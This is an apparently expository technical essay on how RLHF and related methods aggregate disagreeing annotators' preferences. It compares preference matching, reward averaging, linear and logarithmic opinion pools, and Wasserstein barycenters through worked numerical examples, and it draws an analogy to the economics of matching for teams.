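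They also measured how lopsided starting models' probabilities are. For each prompt in a dataset, they sampled two responses from a language model and computed the probability of one relative to the other. With both models they tested, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this relative probability was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, because the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token (a word or piece of a word), so it shrinks roughly exponentially as the text gets longer.

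That explanation also limits what we can conclude from the measurement. A model can express the same opinion in many ways, so the probability of one exact text is not the probability of the opinion it expresses. A long response for A's side may be thousands of times less probable than a short one for C's side, even if the model argues for each side equally often.

### Training the policy to match the reward model

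Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, chosen so that the trained policy reproduces the shares implied by the reward model:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_z e^{r(z)}}.$$

They call this preference matching. To find the right penalty, they add to each response's score a term $R$ that depends only on the response's own probability, and maximize $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the quantity

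$$r_i + \frac{d}{d\pi_i}\big[\pi_i R(\pi_i)\big]$$

is the same for every response. Matching requires $r_i = \log \pi_i + \text{constant}$. The derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$ must therefore be $-\log \pi$ plus a constant, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants do not affect which policy is best. The remaining term is $-\log \pi$. Its average over the policy's responses is the Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The developer therefore maximizes the average score plus the entropy, with no $\beta$ to tune. This is the same as standard RLHF with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives every response equal probability.

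In the running example, this method gives A 29%, B 43% and C 29% (rounded), regardless of the starting model. It prevents the collapse to 97%, but the result is far from the first-choice shares of 45%, 20% and 35%. B gets more than twice its share of first choices because 80 annotators rank it second and the Bradley–Terry scores reflect all the comparisons. The two sets of shares would agree if the rankings followed the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists, but these rankings do not.

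The new shares also don't match the comparisons. To match them, the ratio of B's share to A's would have to be 55 to 45, and the ratio of B's to C's would have to be 65 to 35. C's share would then be about two thirds of A's, but the annotators prefer C to A by 55 to 45. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proves that a distribution matching every pair exists only if the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes exactly. Preference matching therefore reproduces the reward model's preferences, including any distortion of the annotators' disagreement.

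The plain version of preference matching also produces bad text. Most possible strings of words are nonsense, and the entropy term rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. Xiao and colleagues measured the problem by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was over 2,300 with preference matching and about 7 with standard RLHF. They therefore applied the entropy term only to responses to which the starting model assigns reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for all others.

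This conditional version reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama-2-7B's responses became more than twice as long. Their reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to preserve variety. The experiment compared the policy only with the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the policy came closer to the annotators' preferences. Xiao and colleagues intend matching only for prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer.

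### What annotators' rewards would average to

Averaging rewards means taking the mean of the annotators' individual rewards for a response, each of which reflects how much that person values it. Rankings do not contain this information, so a Borda score is not an average of rewards, even though people often describe RLHF as maximizing averaged preferences.

Suppose every annotator in the example values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. The 45 supporters of A and the 35 supporters of C value B, their second choice, at 0.2. The 20 supporters of B value C at 0.2. The average rewards are then

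- 0.45 for A,
- $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.36$ for B,
- $0.35 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.39$ for C.

A has the highest average and B the lowest. If the supporters of A and C instead value B at 0.8, nearly as much as their favorite, B's average rises to 0.84, the highest by a wide margin. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a reward model fitted to them puts B first even in the first case, where B has the lowest average.

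Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, make the best case for averaging. They consider a developer who must use one policy for everyone, perhaps because the system cannot tell its users apart or because personalizing answers about truth or safety would be a mistake. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and ask which ways of combining the rewards give a well-defined answer.

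Choices depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, so no comparison could reveal the shift, and it should not change the result. Many rules that sound fair fail this test. One such rule picks the response that gives its worst-off type the highest reward. Suppose type 1 values responses A and B at 1 and 0, while type 2 values them at 0 and 1. The rule calls this a tie. If type 1's rewards are 11 and 10 instead, type 2 is worse off under both responses, and the rule picks B, type 2's favorite.

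Weighted averages pass, because adding a constant to one type's rewards raises every response's average by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other way of combining the rewards passes. They conclude that a single policy should maximize the plain average reward across the population, since unequal weights would need a special justification.

The argument still needs a common unit for different people's rewards. The Bradley–Terry model bases this unit on consistency, so a larger difference between rewards means that a person picks the higher-reward response more often. Someone who chooses erratically is therefore treated as caring little, even if they were tired or found the instructions confusing. Averaging also favors a single response. In the first version of the example, always answering with A maximizes the average reward, even though 55 annotators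 like A least.

Shirali and colleagues show how standard training can fail to favor the option with the highest average reward. In their example, three equally common types of people judge summaries. The first type values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, the second values them at 0, 1 and 4, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other lengths, so they have the highest Borda score. This happens because two of the three types slightly prefer the medium summary in each comparison, and the third type's strong preference for the other summary still counts as only one choice per comparison.

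Shirali and colleagues found a similar gap in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. The Borda rule ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice in every group. The average reward ranked the Republicans' top answer, "not at all likely", first. A modest shift in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. Neither winner shows that the parties were divided.

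These examples do not show how much average reward RLHF usually loses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) proves that the loss can be close to zero when the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs.

Maximizing the average exactly requires knowing something about who made each comparison, since anonymous comparisons cannot identify it even in unlimited numbers. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference between annotator $i$'s rewards for two responses, and $\bar\Delta$ for its average. The share of annotators who prefer the first response is approximately

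$$\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(\Delta_i)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i).$$

Standard training ignores the last term, which pulls the share toward one half when annotators' rewards differ widely. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance from pairs of comparisons by the same annotator and use it to approximately correct direct preference optimization.

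If one annotator of every type labels every pair, an exact method exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Such agreement is informative because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone picks the first response rather than everyone picking the second are $e^{\sum_i \Delta_i}$, and this sum gives the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that trains the policy directly on comparisons can both find the best policy and use the pairs on which types disagree. To use all the data, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average them, which takes more computation.

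### When the model overrules everyone

So far we have assumed that each response's score can be set independently. But a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it computes scores from features of the text, and changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They prove that a model trained with Bradley–Terry, or with any of a broad family of similar methods, can rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A.

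A small version of their construction has four responses with two features each. Sixty annotators give the features weights of 1 and 4, and forty give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60 | Score for the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.50 |
| X | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.32 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

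All one hundred annotators prefer Z to Y, the sixty because Z has more of the second feature and the forty because it has less of the first. The Bradley–Terry fit uses only who preferred what, and its best weights are about 0.19 for the first feature and 0.13 for the second, a compromise that neither group holds. Because the first weight is positive, Z loses score for having less of the first feature, and the second weight is too small to make up for that loss, so Y scores higher than Z.

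The mistake remains after fitting because Y and Z have nearly the same features. Correcting their order would improve the loss very little, and the change in weights would make the predictions for the other pairs worse. This could not happen if each response could have its own score and the developer compared all pairs equally often, because a response that everyone prefers to another would then also have the higher Borda score.

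The error in this example is tiny, and a policy would produce Y and Z almost equally often. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and do not estimate how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Real models also learn their features during training rather than using fixed ones. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work by Hollender and Kraiczy shows that the failure also occurs in richer kinds of reward model.

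Taking the majority on each pair first does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can violate unanimity, because it treats a preference that everyone shares the same as one that 51% hold. Their alternative builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This ranking can be computed efficiently from just the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous preferences, both of which a developer could estimate from a sample of annotators. The output is still a single ranking, so it does not reflect the sizes of the majorities.

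## What does it mean to average several distributions?

A reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons reduces the hundred annotators to one score per response. A developer who wants a target distribution can instead represent each annotator with a distribution over answers and average the distributions. An annotator's distribution might come from a model trained to imitate that person. If the annotator is certain, the distribution puts all the probability on one answer. The same methods work for groups of annotators when each group has its own soft label.

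The mean of several numbers is the number with the smallest total squared distance to them. A barycenter applies this idea to distributions. If the annotators or groups have distributions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that add up to one, the barycenter is the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i\, D(p_i, q),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. In the running example, the three groups have weights of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. The choice of $D$ determines what kind of average comes out.

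### The linear and logarithmic pools

The KL divergence, which penalizes drift in RLHF, is one possible measure:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It usually changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places, so it gives two different barycenters. Suppose first that the developer measures the divergence from each annotator to the target. Write $\bar p = \sum_i w_i p_i$ for the weighted average of the annotators' probabilities. Then

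$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero exactly when $q = \bar p$. The barycenter is therefore the plain weighted average, called the linear pool. *Clustered KL-barycenter design for policy evaluation* (Weissmann, Freihaut et al., 2025) calls it the KL-barycenter. A classifier trained on every annotator's label with the usual logarithmic loss has the same target, because that loss differs from the sum above only by a constant.

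Now suppose the developer measures the divergence from the target to each annotator. Let $g$ be the weighted geometric mean of the annotators' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g) - \log Z.$$

The minimum is at $q = g$, the logarithmic pool. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) also derives both pools from the KL divergence.

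Suppose one annotator gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each. With equal weights, the linear pool gives the first label 0.70. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the annotators' odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which is 3 to 1. It therefore gives the first label 0.75, which is closer to the more confident annotator's probability.

The pools differ most when someone gives a response zero probability. One such annotator removes the response from the logarithmic pool. The linear pool gives every response at least $w_i\,p_i(y)$, so if a group with 20% of the weight always chooses B, B gets at least 20%. This guarantee is weak for a very small group. Weissmann and colleagues, who use the linear pool to collect data for testing many policies at once, found that an unusual policy is diluted as more policies are added. To address this, they sort the policies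 into clusters and give each cluster its own barycenter.

Reward averaging is a logarithmic pool in disguise. Suppose a developer trains a separate policy for each annotator, with the same starting model and the same $\beta$. Each policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}$, so their weighted geometric mean is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}.$$

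Training on the average reward produces the logarithmic pool of the annotators' policies. Suppose the rewards are those from the running example in which each annotator's second choice is worth 0.2, and the starting model gives the three responses equal probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, each annotator's own policy gives their favorite more than 99.9% of the time. The linear pool of these policies is 45% A, 20% B and 35% C, while the logarithmic pool is 51% A, 21% B and 28% C. As $\beta$ shrinks, the linear pool preserves the split among annotators, but the logarithmic pool loses it. With $\beta = 0.01$, the linear pool is unchanged, while the logarithmic pool gives A 99.7% of the time.

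### Which pool has the better justification?

Researchers in opinion pooling, the study of how to combine several people's probabilities, compare pools by the conditions they satisfy. Both pools preserve unanimity, meaning that if everyone gives the same distribution, the pool returns it.

Another condition, marginalization, requires that merging two labels before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. Suppose one annotator gives a post an 80% chance of being hate speech, 10% of being offensive and 10% of being normal, and a second annotator swaps the first two figures. Both give "normal" 10%, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool gives it 15%, because the annotators' disagreement about the other two labels lowers the pooled probabilities of both. If the developer merges "hate speech" and "offensive" into one label before pooling, the logarithmic pool gives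 "normal" 10%. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), when there are more than two outcomes, only the linear pool both preserves unanimity and makes the pooled probability of an event depend solely on each person's probability for that event. This favors the linear pool for soft labels, since a developer's list of labels is often somewhat arbitrary.

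One advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether options are removed before or after pooling. Suppose a filter blocks response A, and take the policies with $\beta = 0.1$ again. With linear pooling, B gets 36% of the remaining probability if the developer removes A after pooling, but 60% if the developer first removes A from each annotator's policy, because A's supporters mostly switch to B. The logarithmic pool gives B 43% in either order. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that removing options never changes the ratios among the others in a logarithmic pool. More generally, this pool is externally Bayesian, meaning that people can update on shared evidence before or after pooling with the same result. Like a Bayesian update, further training on a shared reward multiplies each response's probability by a factor, so it can also be done before or after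 logarithmic pooling.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) gives a theorem showing that the logarithmic pool is the only rule that is externally Bayesian, preserves unanimity and, roughly speaking, bases each outcome's pooled probability on people's probabilities for that outcome. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can satisfy both marginalization and external Bayesianity. It also reports an objection from Dennis Lindley and other statisticians, who saw no reason why a group's distribution should behave like one person's beliefs. That objection is persuasive for a target distribution because it describes a population.

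Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the linear pool can be justified procedurally, as a fair way to give people a say, but not epistemically, as the best way to find the truth. They argue that geometric (logarithmic) pooling can be justified epistemically. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, give it a Bayesian justification, though only under restrictive conditions.

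Another epistemic argument compares a pool with trusting a randomly chosen expert. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that every proper loss function (one that rewards honest probabilities) has a matching pool that guarantees the largest improvement over this strategy. For the logarithmic loss, this is the logarithmic pool, which improves on the random expert by $-\log Z$ whichever outcome occurs. The argument suits weather forecasts, where the next day shows who was right. The procedural case for the linear pool matters more for contested political prompts, because they have no such outcome.

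The 2013 paper *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* supports the epistemic complaint with an example in which Mr. X asks two professors for the probability of each combination of where Richard Nixon lives (New Jersey or California) and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks Nixon probably is an extraterrestrial, Mr. X should stop trusting that professor about the address as well. A linear pool with fixed weights doesn't make this adjustment, because the pooled probability of an address depends only on the professors' probabilities for that address. A developer can deal with this by removing careless annotators before pooling.

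Lee and colleagues, who study how a neural network might combine several internal agents, ask whether everyone can gain from a pool. They let $\log p_i(y)$ stand for the value that agent $i$ places on outcome $y$. An agent's gain from replacing its own distribution with the pool $q$ is then

$$H(p_i) - H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. A linear pool has at least as much entropy as its members have on average, so the weighted average of their gains cannot be positive. It can therefore never benefit one member without harming another. The logarithmic pool has the same problem with two outcomes, but with three or more it can sometimes benefit everyone. This measure assumes that someone who gives a response 60% would be happiest to see it every time. An annotator who wants a 60-to-40 mix would count that as a loss, so the result is a weak argument against the linear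 pool as a target distribution.

### Averaging along a scale

Both pools ignore how similar the options are. On a rating scale, 4 is closer to 5 than to 1, but the KL divergence treats the ratings as unrelated labels. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this closeness by measuring how far probability mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. Its most common version weights the mass by the square of the distance it moves.

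On a line, the cheapest plan keeps the mass in order, so the lowest part of one distribution moves to the lowest part of the other. Let the quantile $Q_p(u)$ be the value at or below which a share $u$ of the distribution $p$ lies. Then

$$W_2^2(p,q) = \int_0^1 \big(Q_p(u) - Q_q(u)\big)^2\, du.$$

The barycenter has to minimize $\sum_i w_i\,(Q_{p_i}(u) - Q_q(u))^2$ at every $u$. The ordinary mean minimizes a sum of squares, so the solution is

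$$Q_q(u) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_{p_i}(u).$$

*Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions* (Androulakis, Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos, 2026) notes that this always gives a valid distribution, because an average of nondecreasing functions is also nondecreasing.

Suppose two equally large groups of annotators rate a response. The first group splits evenly between 1 and 2, and the second splits evenly between 4 and 5. The linear pool gives each of these four ratings 25%. The logarithmic pool is undefined, because every rating has zero probability in at least one group. The Wasserstein barycenter averages the lower halves of the two groups, at 1 and 4, and the upper halves, at 2 and 5. This puts half the mass on 2.5 and half on 3.5, although nobody gave either rating.

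*Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters* (Pereira and Amini, 2025) describes how mixing distributions generally differs from taking their Wasserstein barycenter. Mixing two single-peaked distributions gives a distribution with two peaks, whose heights change with the weights. The Wasserstein barycenter has one peak, which moves between the original two as the weights change.

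The barycenter can keep each annotator's own uncertainty, but it averages away the disagreement between annotators, which a target distribution is usually meant to preserve. In this example, each group's ratings have a variance of 0.25, and so does the barycenter, but the linear pool has a variance of 2.5. The linear pool's variance is the sum of the average variance within the groups (0.25) and the variance between their means (2.25). *How should we aggregate ratings?* (Raban, 2024) proves that the barycenter's variance never exceeds the average variance within the groups.

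### Certain annotators and a single winner

If every annotator is certain, they have no uncertainty of their own, and the barycenter collapses. Place A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2 on a line from one side of the political issue to the other. Each annotator's distribution is a single point, so the Wasserstein barycenter is also a single point:

$$0.45 \times 0 + 0.20 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 2 = 0.9.$$

This follows from a general result in *Numerical methods for matching for teams and Wasserstein barycenters* (Carlier, Oberman and Oudet, 2014). The paper shows that a barycenter under squared distance can put mass only on weighted averages formed by taking one point from each distribution. If each distribution has one point, there is only one such average.

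No response lies at 0.9, so a barycenter restricted to the three existing responses puts all its probability on B, the nearest one. This again selects a single response and loses the split of 45, 20 and 35 that a developer may have hoped to preserve.

B also wins both of its majority comparisons, but the barycenter picks it only because it lies between A and C. The barycenter uses only the annotators' first choices and the distances between responses, so different distances can produce different winners. A response's score is the weighted sum of its squared distances from the annotators' favorites, and lower is better. A mixture's score is the average of its members' scores, so the best single response always does at least as well as any mixture.

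| Distances between responses | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one unit apart | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.65 | A |
| A at 0, B at 1, C at 2 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 2.00 | B |
| A at 0, C at 1, B at 2 | 1.15 | 2.15 | 0.65 | C |

In the first row, all the responses are equally far apart, and the result is the plurality winner. The last row might describe responses arranged by length instead of political position. A developer can make any of the three responses win by choosing the distances between them, even if the votes stay the same.

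Texts have no natural positions on a line, so somebody has to supply these distances. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the cost of moving mass determines what an algorithm treats as similar, and lists a badly chosen cost among the causes of failure. A common choice is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent texts. But two essays on opposite sides of an issue may share their topic, style and most of their words, so their embeddings can be close together. The average of several embeddings may also not correspond to any actual text. Linear and logarithmic pools avoid these problems, but they treat two paraphrases of one answer as unrelated.

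### When people use a scale differently

Averaging quantiles makes sense when annotators differ in how they use a scale. Raban gives the example of two people who each rate a movie 9 out of 10. One usually gives ratings between 3 and 7, so a 9 is exceptional praise. The other gives half of all movies a 9 and the rest a 10, so the same 9 puts the movie in the bottom half.

Raban's method has three steps:

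1. Compute the Wasserstein barycenter of the users' rating distributions. This is the common scale.
2. Replace each rating with the value at the same quantile of the common scale, and average the converted ratings for each item.
3. Disagreement pulls these averages toward the middle, so stretch them to fit the common scale again, keeping their order.

For example, suppose one annotator rates responses D, E and F at 7, 5 and 3, and another rates them at 8, 10 and 9. The first annotator's scale is 3, 5, 7 and the second's is 8, 9, 10, so the common scale is 5.5, 7, 8.5.

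| Response | Original ratings | Plain average | Converted ratings | Average after conversion | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 and 8 | 7.5 | 8.5 and 5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 5 and 10 | 7.5 | 7 and 8.5 | 7.75 | 8.5 |
| F | 3 and 9 | 6 | 5.5 and 7 | 6.25 | 5.5 |

D and E have the same plain average because the first annotator's ratings are spread twice as widely as the second's, which gives the first annotator twice the influence. After conversion, both annotators have equal influence and E has the higher average.

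Raban proves that if users disagree about the order of items, the plain average can miss an item's true quality no matter how many users there are. The new estimator's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ users. If everyone agrees on the order, the two methods give the same result. Raban defines true quality by consensus, taking the barycenter of the population's scales as the true scale and the order of the average converted ratings as the true order. The proofs therefore show that the method recovers this consensus, but not that the barycenter is the right scale.

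Raban tested the new estimator on 46 million ratings of Japanese animation by more than 300,000 users, comparing its top 50 shows with the top 50 by plain averages. With the new estimator, 70.0% of a typical user's ratings for the top 50 were at or above that user's own average, compared with 64.9% with plain averages. Both rankings matched majority preferences between pairs of shows about 85% of the time. The gain is modest, and only a randomized trial could show whether users would like the new recommendations better. Raban's theorem for incomplete data also assumes that the choice of items is independent of how people rate, but people choose what they watch.

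Differences in scale were also the smaller part of the disagreement. On an index from 0 to 1, where 1 is full agreement, the users' rating scales scored 0.81, but their ratings of individual shows scored only 0.18. A single final rating hides the larger part, which was about which shows are good. A developer could instead use the barycenter only to remove differences in scale, then combine the converted ratings with a linear pool, which would preserve differences in opinion. Response D would then have a soft label of 50% at 8.5 and 50% at 5.5.

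Conversion can also remove real differences in values. In the hate speech data that Muhumuza and colleagues studied, annotators often saw the same offensive words but applied different thresholds. An annotator who rates most posts as harmful may use the scale differently or object to more posts, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

### The cost of computing a barycenter

A linear pool is easy to sample from, even with language models. The developer picks an annotator at random, according to the weights, and draws a response from that annotator's model. Lee and colleagues therefore equate the linear pool with random dictatorship, and when each annotator is certain of one response, it is the proportional lottery. The logarithmic pool is harder to sample from because $Z$ is a sum over all possible texts. Averaging the models' log-probabilities for each next token is easy, but it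 generally gives a different distribution from pooling whole texts.

Computing a Wasserstein barycenter on a line takes little more than sorting. For the general case, Carlier and colleagues use linear programming. If each of $n$ annotators has a distribution over $N$ points and the barycenter also has $N$ points, the program has $nN^2$ variables. With 1,600 points, a single pair of distributions needs 2.56 million variables, which in 2014 was close to the limit of the software they tried. A hundred annotators would need 256 million. Later methods are faster because they compute a slightly blurred solution, but the amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of points. For a language model, the points would have to be a sample of responses, and the developer would have to repeat the calculation for every prompt.

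### Barycenters of reward functions

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no language model trained on a Wasserstein barycenter of annotators' judgments. The nearest experiment is in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (Millard and Baheri, 2026), which combines reward functions learned by simulated robots. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. In the federated version, each robot does this with its own data and sends only the reward function to a central server.

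The server computes each robot's reward for every state-action pair on a grid. It adds a constant to make the rewards positive, rescales them to sum to one, and finds the barycenter of these distributions. It then converts the barycenter back into a reward function. The usual alternative is to average the parameters of the robots' reward functions.

In the main test, robots had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding obstacles. On layouts that no robot had trained on, the barycenter succeeded 83% of the time on the smallest grid and 81% on the largest, compared with 78% and 75% for parameter averaging. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points on the largest grid. Another test gave some robots less time to learn. On the layouts the robots had trained on, the two methods tied at 82% when every robot had its full training time, but the barycenter led by 85% to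 80% when half of them had less. On harder control tasks, Millard and Baheri could use only coarse grids, and there the barycenter did noticeably worse than averaging.

All the robots in this experiment have the same goal, so the differences between their reward functions are mostly errors that a good method should remove. Annotators with different values, however, have no shared reward function to recover. In the running example, with second choices worth 0.2 and the responses at 0, 1 and 2, the same procedure without blurring would put 83% of the reward on B, 17% on C and none on A. Response A would rank last, although it has the most first choices and the highest average reward.

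## What does economic matching theory say about a barycenter?

In the earlier rating example, the Wasserstein barycenter put half its mass on 2.5 and half on 3.5, although nobody gave either rating. Economists reach the same distribution, for one kind of cost, when they ask how people who want different things form teams if they can pay each other. The result depends on these payments, and annotators do not pay each other, so it does not show that annotators would accept the barycenter as a compromise.

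### A market for teams

Carlier and Ekeland (2010), in *Matching for teams*, study goods that take a whole team to produce. A new house, for example, needs a buyer and several builders, such as a plumber, an electrician and a mason. They all have to work on the same house, but they prefer different ones. As Carlier and colleagues describe it, some masons are used to cheap bricks and others to luxury stone, and an electrician may live far from the site.

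The population consists of several groups of equal size, and each team has exactly one member from every group. A team makes one common choice $z$, such as the design of the house. A member of group $i$ with type $x_i$ bears a cost $c_i(x_i,z)$ and receives a payment $\varphi_i(z)$ from the rest of the team, which is negative for those who pay. The market is in equilibrium under three conditions:

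1. The payments within a team sum to zero, so $\sum_i \varphi_i(z) = 0$ for every $z$.
2. Everyone picks a $z$ that minimizes their net cost, $c_i(x_i,z) - \varphi_i(z)$.
3. The choices have the same distribution $\nu$ in every group, so every team has all its members.

Nobody assigns people to teams. Each person looks at the payments and picks a $z$, and people who picked the same $z$ work together.

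Carlier and Ekeland prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the costs are continuous and the sets of types and choices are compact (on a line, closed and bounded). They also prove that the equilibrium distributions of choices are exactly those that minimize

$$\sum_i W_{c_i}(\mu_i, \nu).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the distribution of types in group $i$, and $W_{c_i}(\mu_i,\nu)$ is the least cost of matching that group to the distribution of choices $\nu$.

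It is easy to see why an equilibrium minimizes the total cost. Let $m_i(x_i)$ be the lowest net cost that a person of type $x_i$ can get. For every choice $z$,

$$c_i(x_i,z) \ge m_i(x_i) + \varphi_i(z),$$

with equality for the choices people make in equilibrium. Adding this up over the members of any team cancels the payments, so the team's total cost is at least the sum of its members' $m_i(x_i)$. Everyone belongs to one team however the teams form, so the average of this lower bound is always the same. The equilibrium reaches it.

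Neufeld and Xiang (2023) explain in *Feasible approximation of matching equilibria for large-scale matching for teams problems* that the equilibrium distribution is a Wasserstein barycenter when each person's cost is the squared distance between their type and the team's choice, multiplied by a weight for their group. The barycenter uses the same weights.

### The rating example as a market

Carlier and Ekeland write about buyers and producers, not annotators. Neufeld and Xiang remark that the model can also describe "consensus making" among several populations, but they do not apply it to labels or ratings. Treating annotators as traders is therefore an analogy that goes beyond these papers.

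In the example, half of the first group rate a response 1 and half rate it 2, while the second group splits evenly between 4 and 5. Suppose each rater is paired with someone from the other group, and the two must agree on a rating $z$. A rater's cost is the squared distance between $z$ and their own rating. The rater from the second group also pays the rater from the first group 3 units for each point by which $z$ exceeds 1. The table gives each rater's net cost, which is negative if the payment they receive is larger than their squared distance.

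| Agreed rating | Payment | Rater at 1 | Rater at 2 | Rater at 4 | Rater at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | **−2.25** | −4.25 | **6.75** | 10.75 |
| 3 | 6 | −2 | −5 | 7 | 10 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | −1.25 | **−5.25** | 7.75 | **9.75** |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | −5 | 9 | 10 |

The raters at 1 and 4 both do best at 2.5, and the raters at 2 and 5 both do best at 3.5. No rating between the rows does better. For the rater at 1, the squared distance grows at the rate $2(z-1)$ as $z$ increases, and this rate equals the payment of 3 per point at $z = 2.5$. The same calculation works for the other three raters. All the equilibrium conditions therefore hold, and the agreed ratings are those of the barycenter.

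Each pair has a total cost of $1.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 4.5$. If the rater at 1 were instead paired with the rater at 5, and the rater at 2 with the rater at 4, the best meeting point for both pairs would be 3. Their total costs would be 8 and 2, an average of 5.

The payments lead raters to accept these compromises, but the theorem does not determine how gains and costs are divided between the groups. Carlier and Ekeland note that adding a constant to one group's payments and subtracting it from another's leaves the equilibrium intact. If every payment in the example falls by 6, all four raters still make the same choices and the barycenter stays the same. However, the first group's average gain of 3.75 becomes an average cost of 2.25, and the second group's average cost falls from 8.25 to 2.25.

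### What happens without payments

Without payments, every rater's best choice is their own rating. The first group picks 1 and 2, the second picks 4 and 5, and no pair forms. To get any result, someone has to impose a rule for what a pair does, such as meeting halfway.

Under that rule, both members of a pair bear the same cost, and both want a partner whose rating is close to their own. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Stable Matching as Transport*, call such preferences aligned. They study stable matchings, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their current partners. The pairs behind the barycenter are not stable without payments. The raters at 2 and 4 are only two points apart, so they would leave their partners for each other, and the raters at 1 and 5 would then form a pair.

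| | Pairs | Agreed ratings | Cost to each rater | Average cost of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With payments | 1 and 4; 2 and 5 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 2.25 for everyone, before payments | 4.5 |
| Without payments | 2 and 4; 1 and 5 | 3 and 3 | 1 for the raters at 2 and 4; 4 for those at 1 and 5 | 5 |

The distribution of agreed ratings changes from an even split between 2.5 and 3.5 to a single point at 3. The average cost rises, and the raters with the most extreme views bear four times as much of it as the moderate ones.

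Payments prevent this by making it worthwhile for the moderate raters to keep their current partners. If the raters at 2 and 4 paired up at 3, their combined cost would be 2. In the market equilibrium, their net costs are −5.25 and 6.75, which add up to 1.5, so no payment between them could make both better off by switching.

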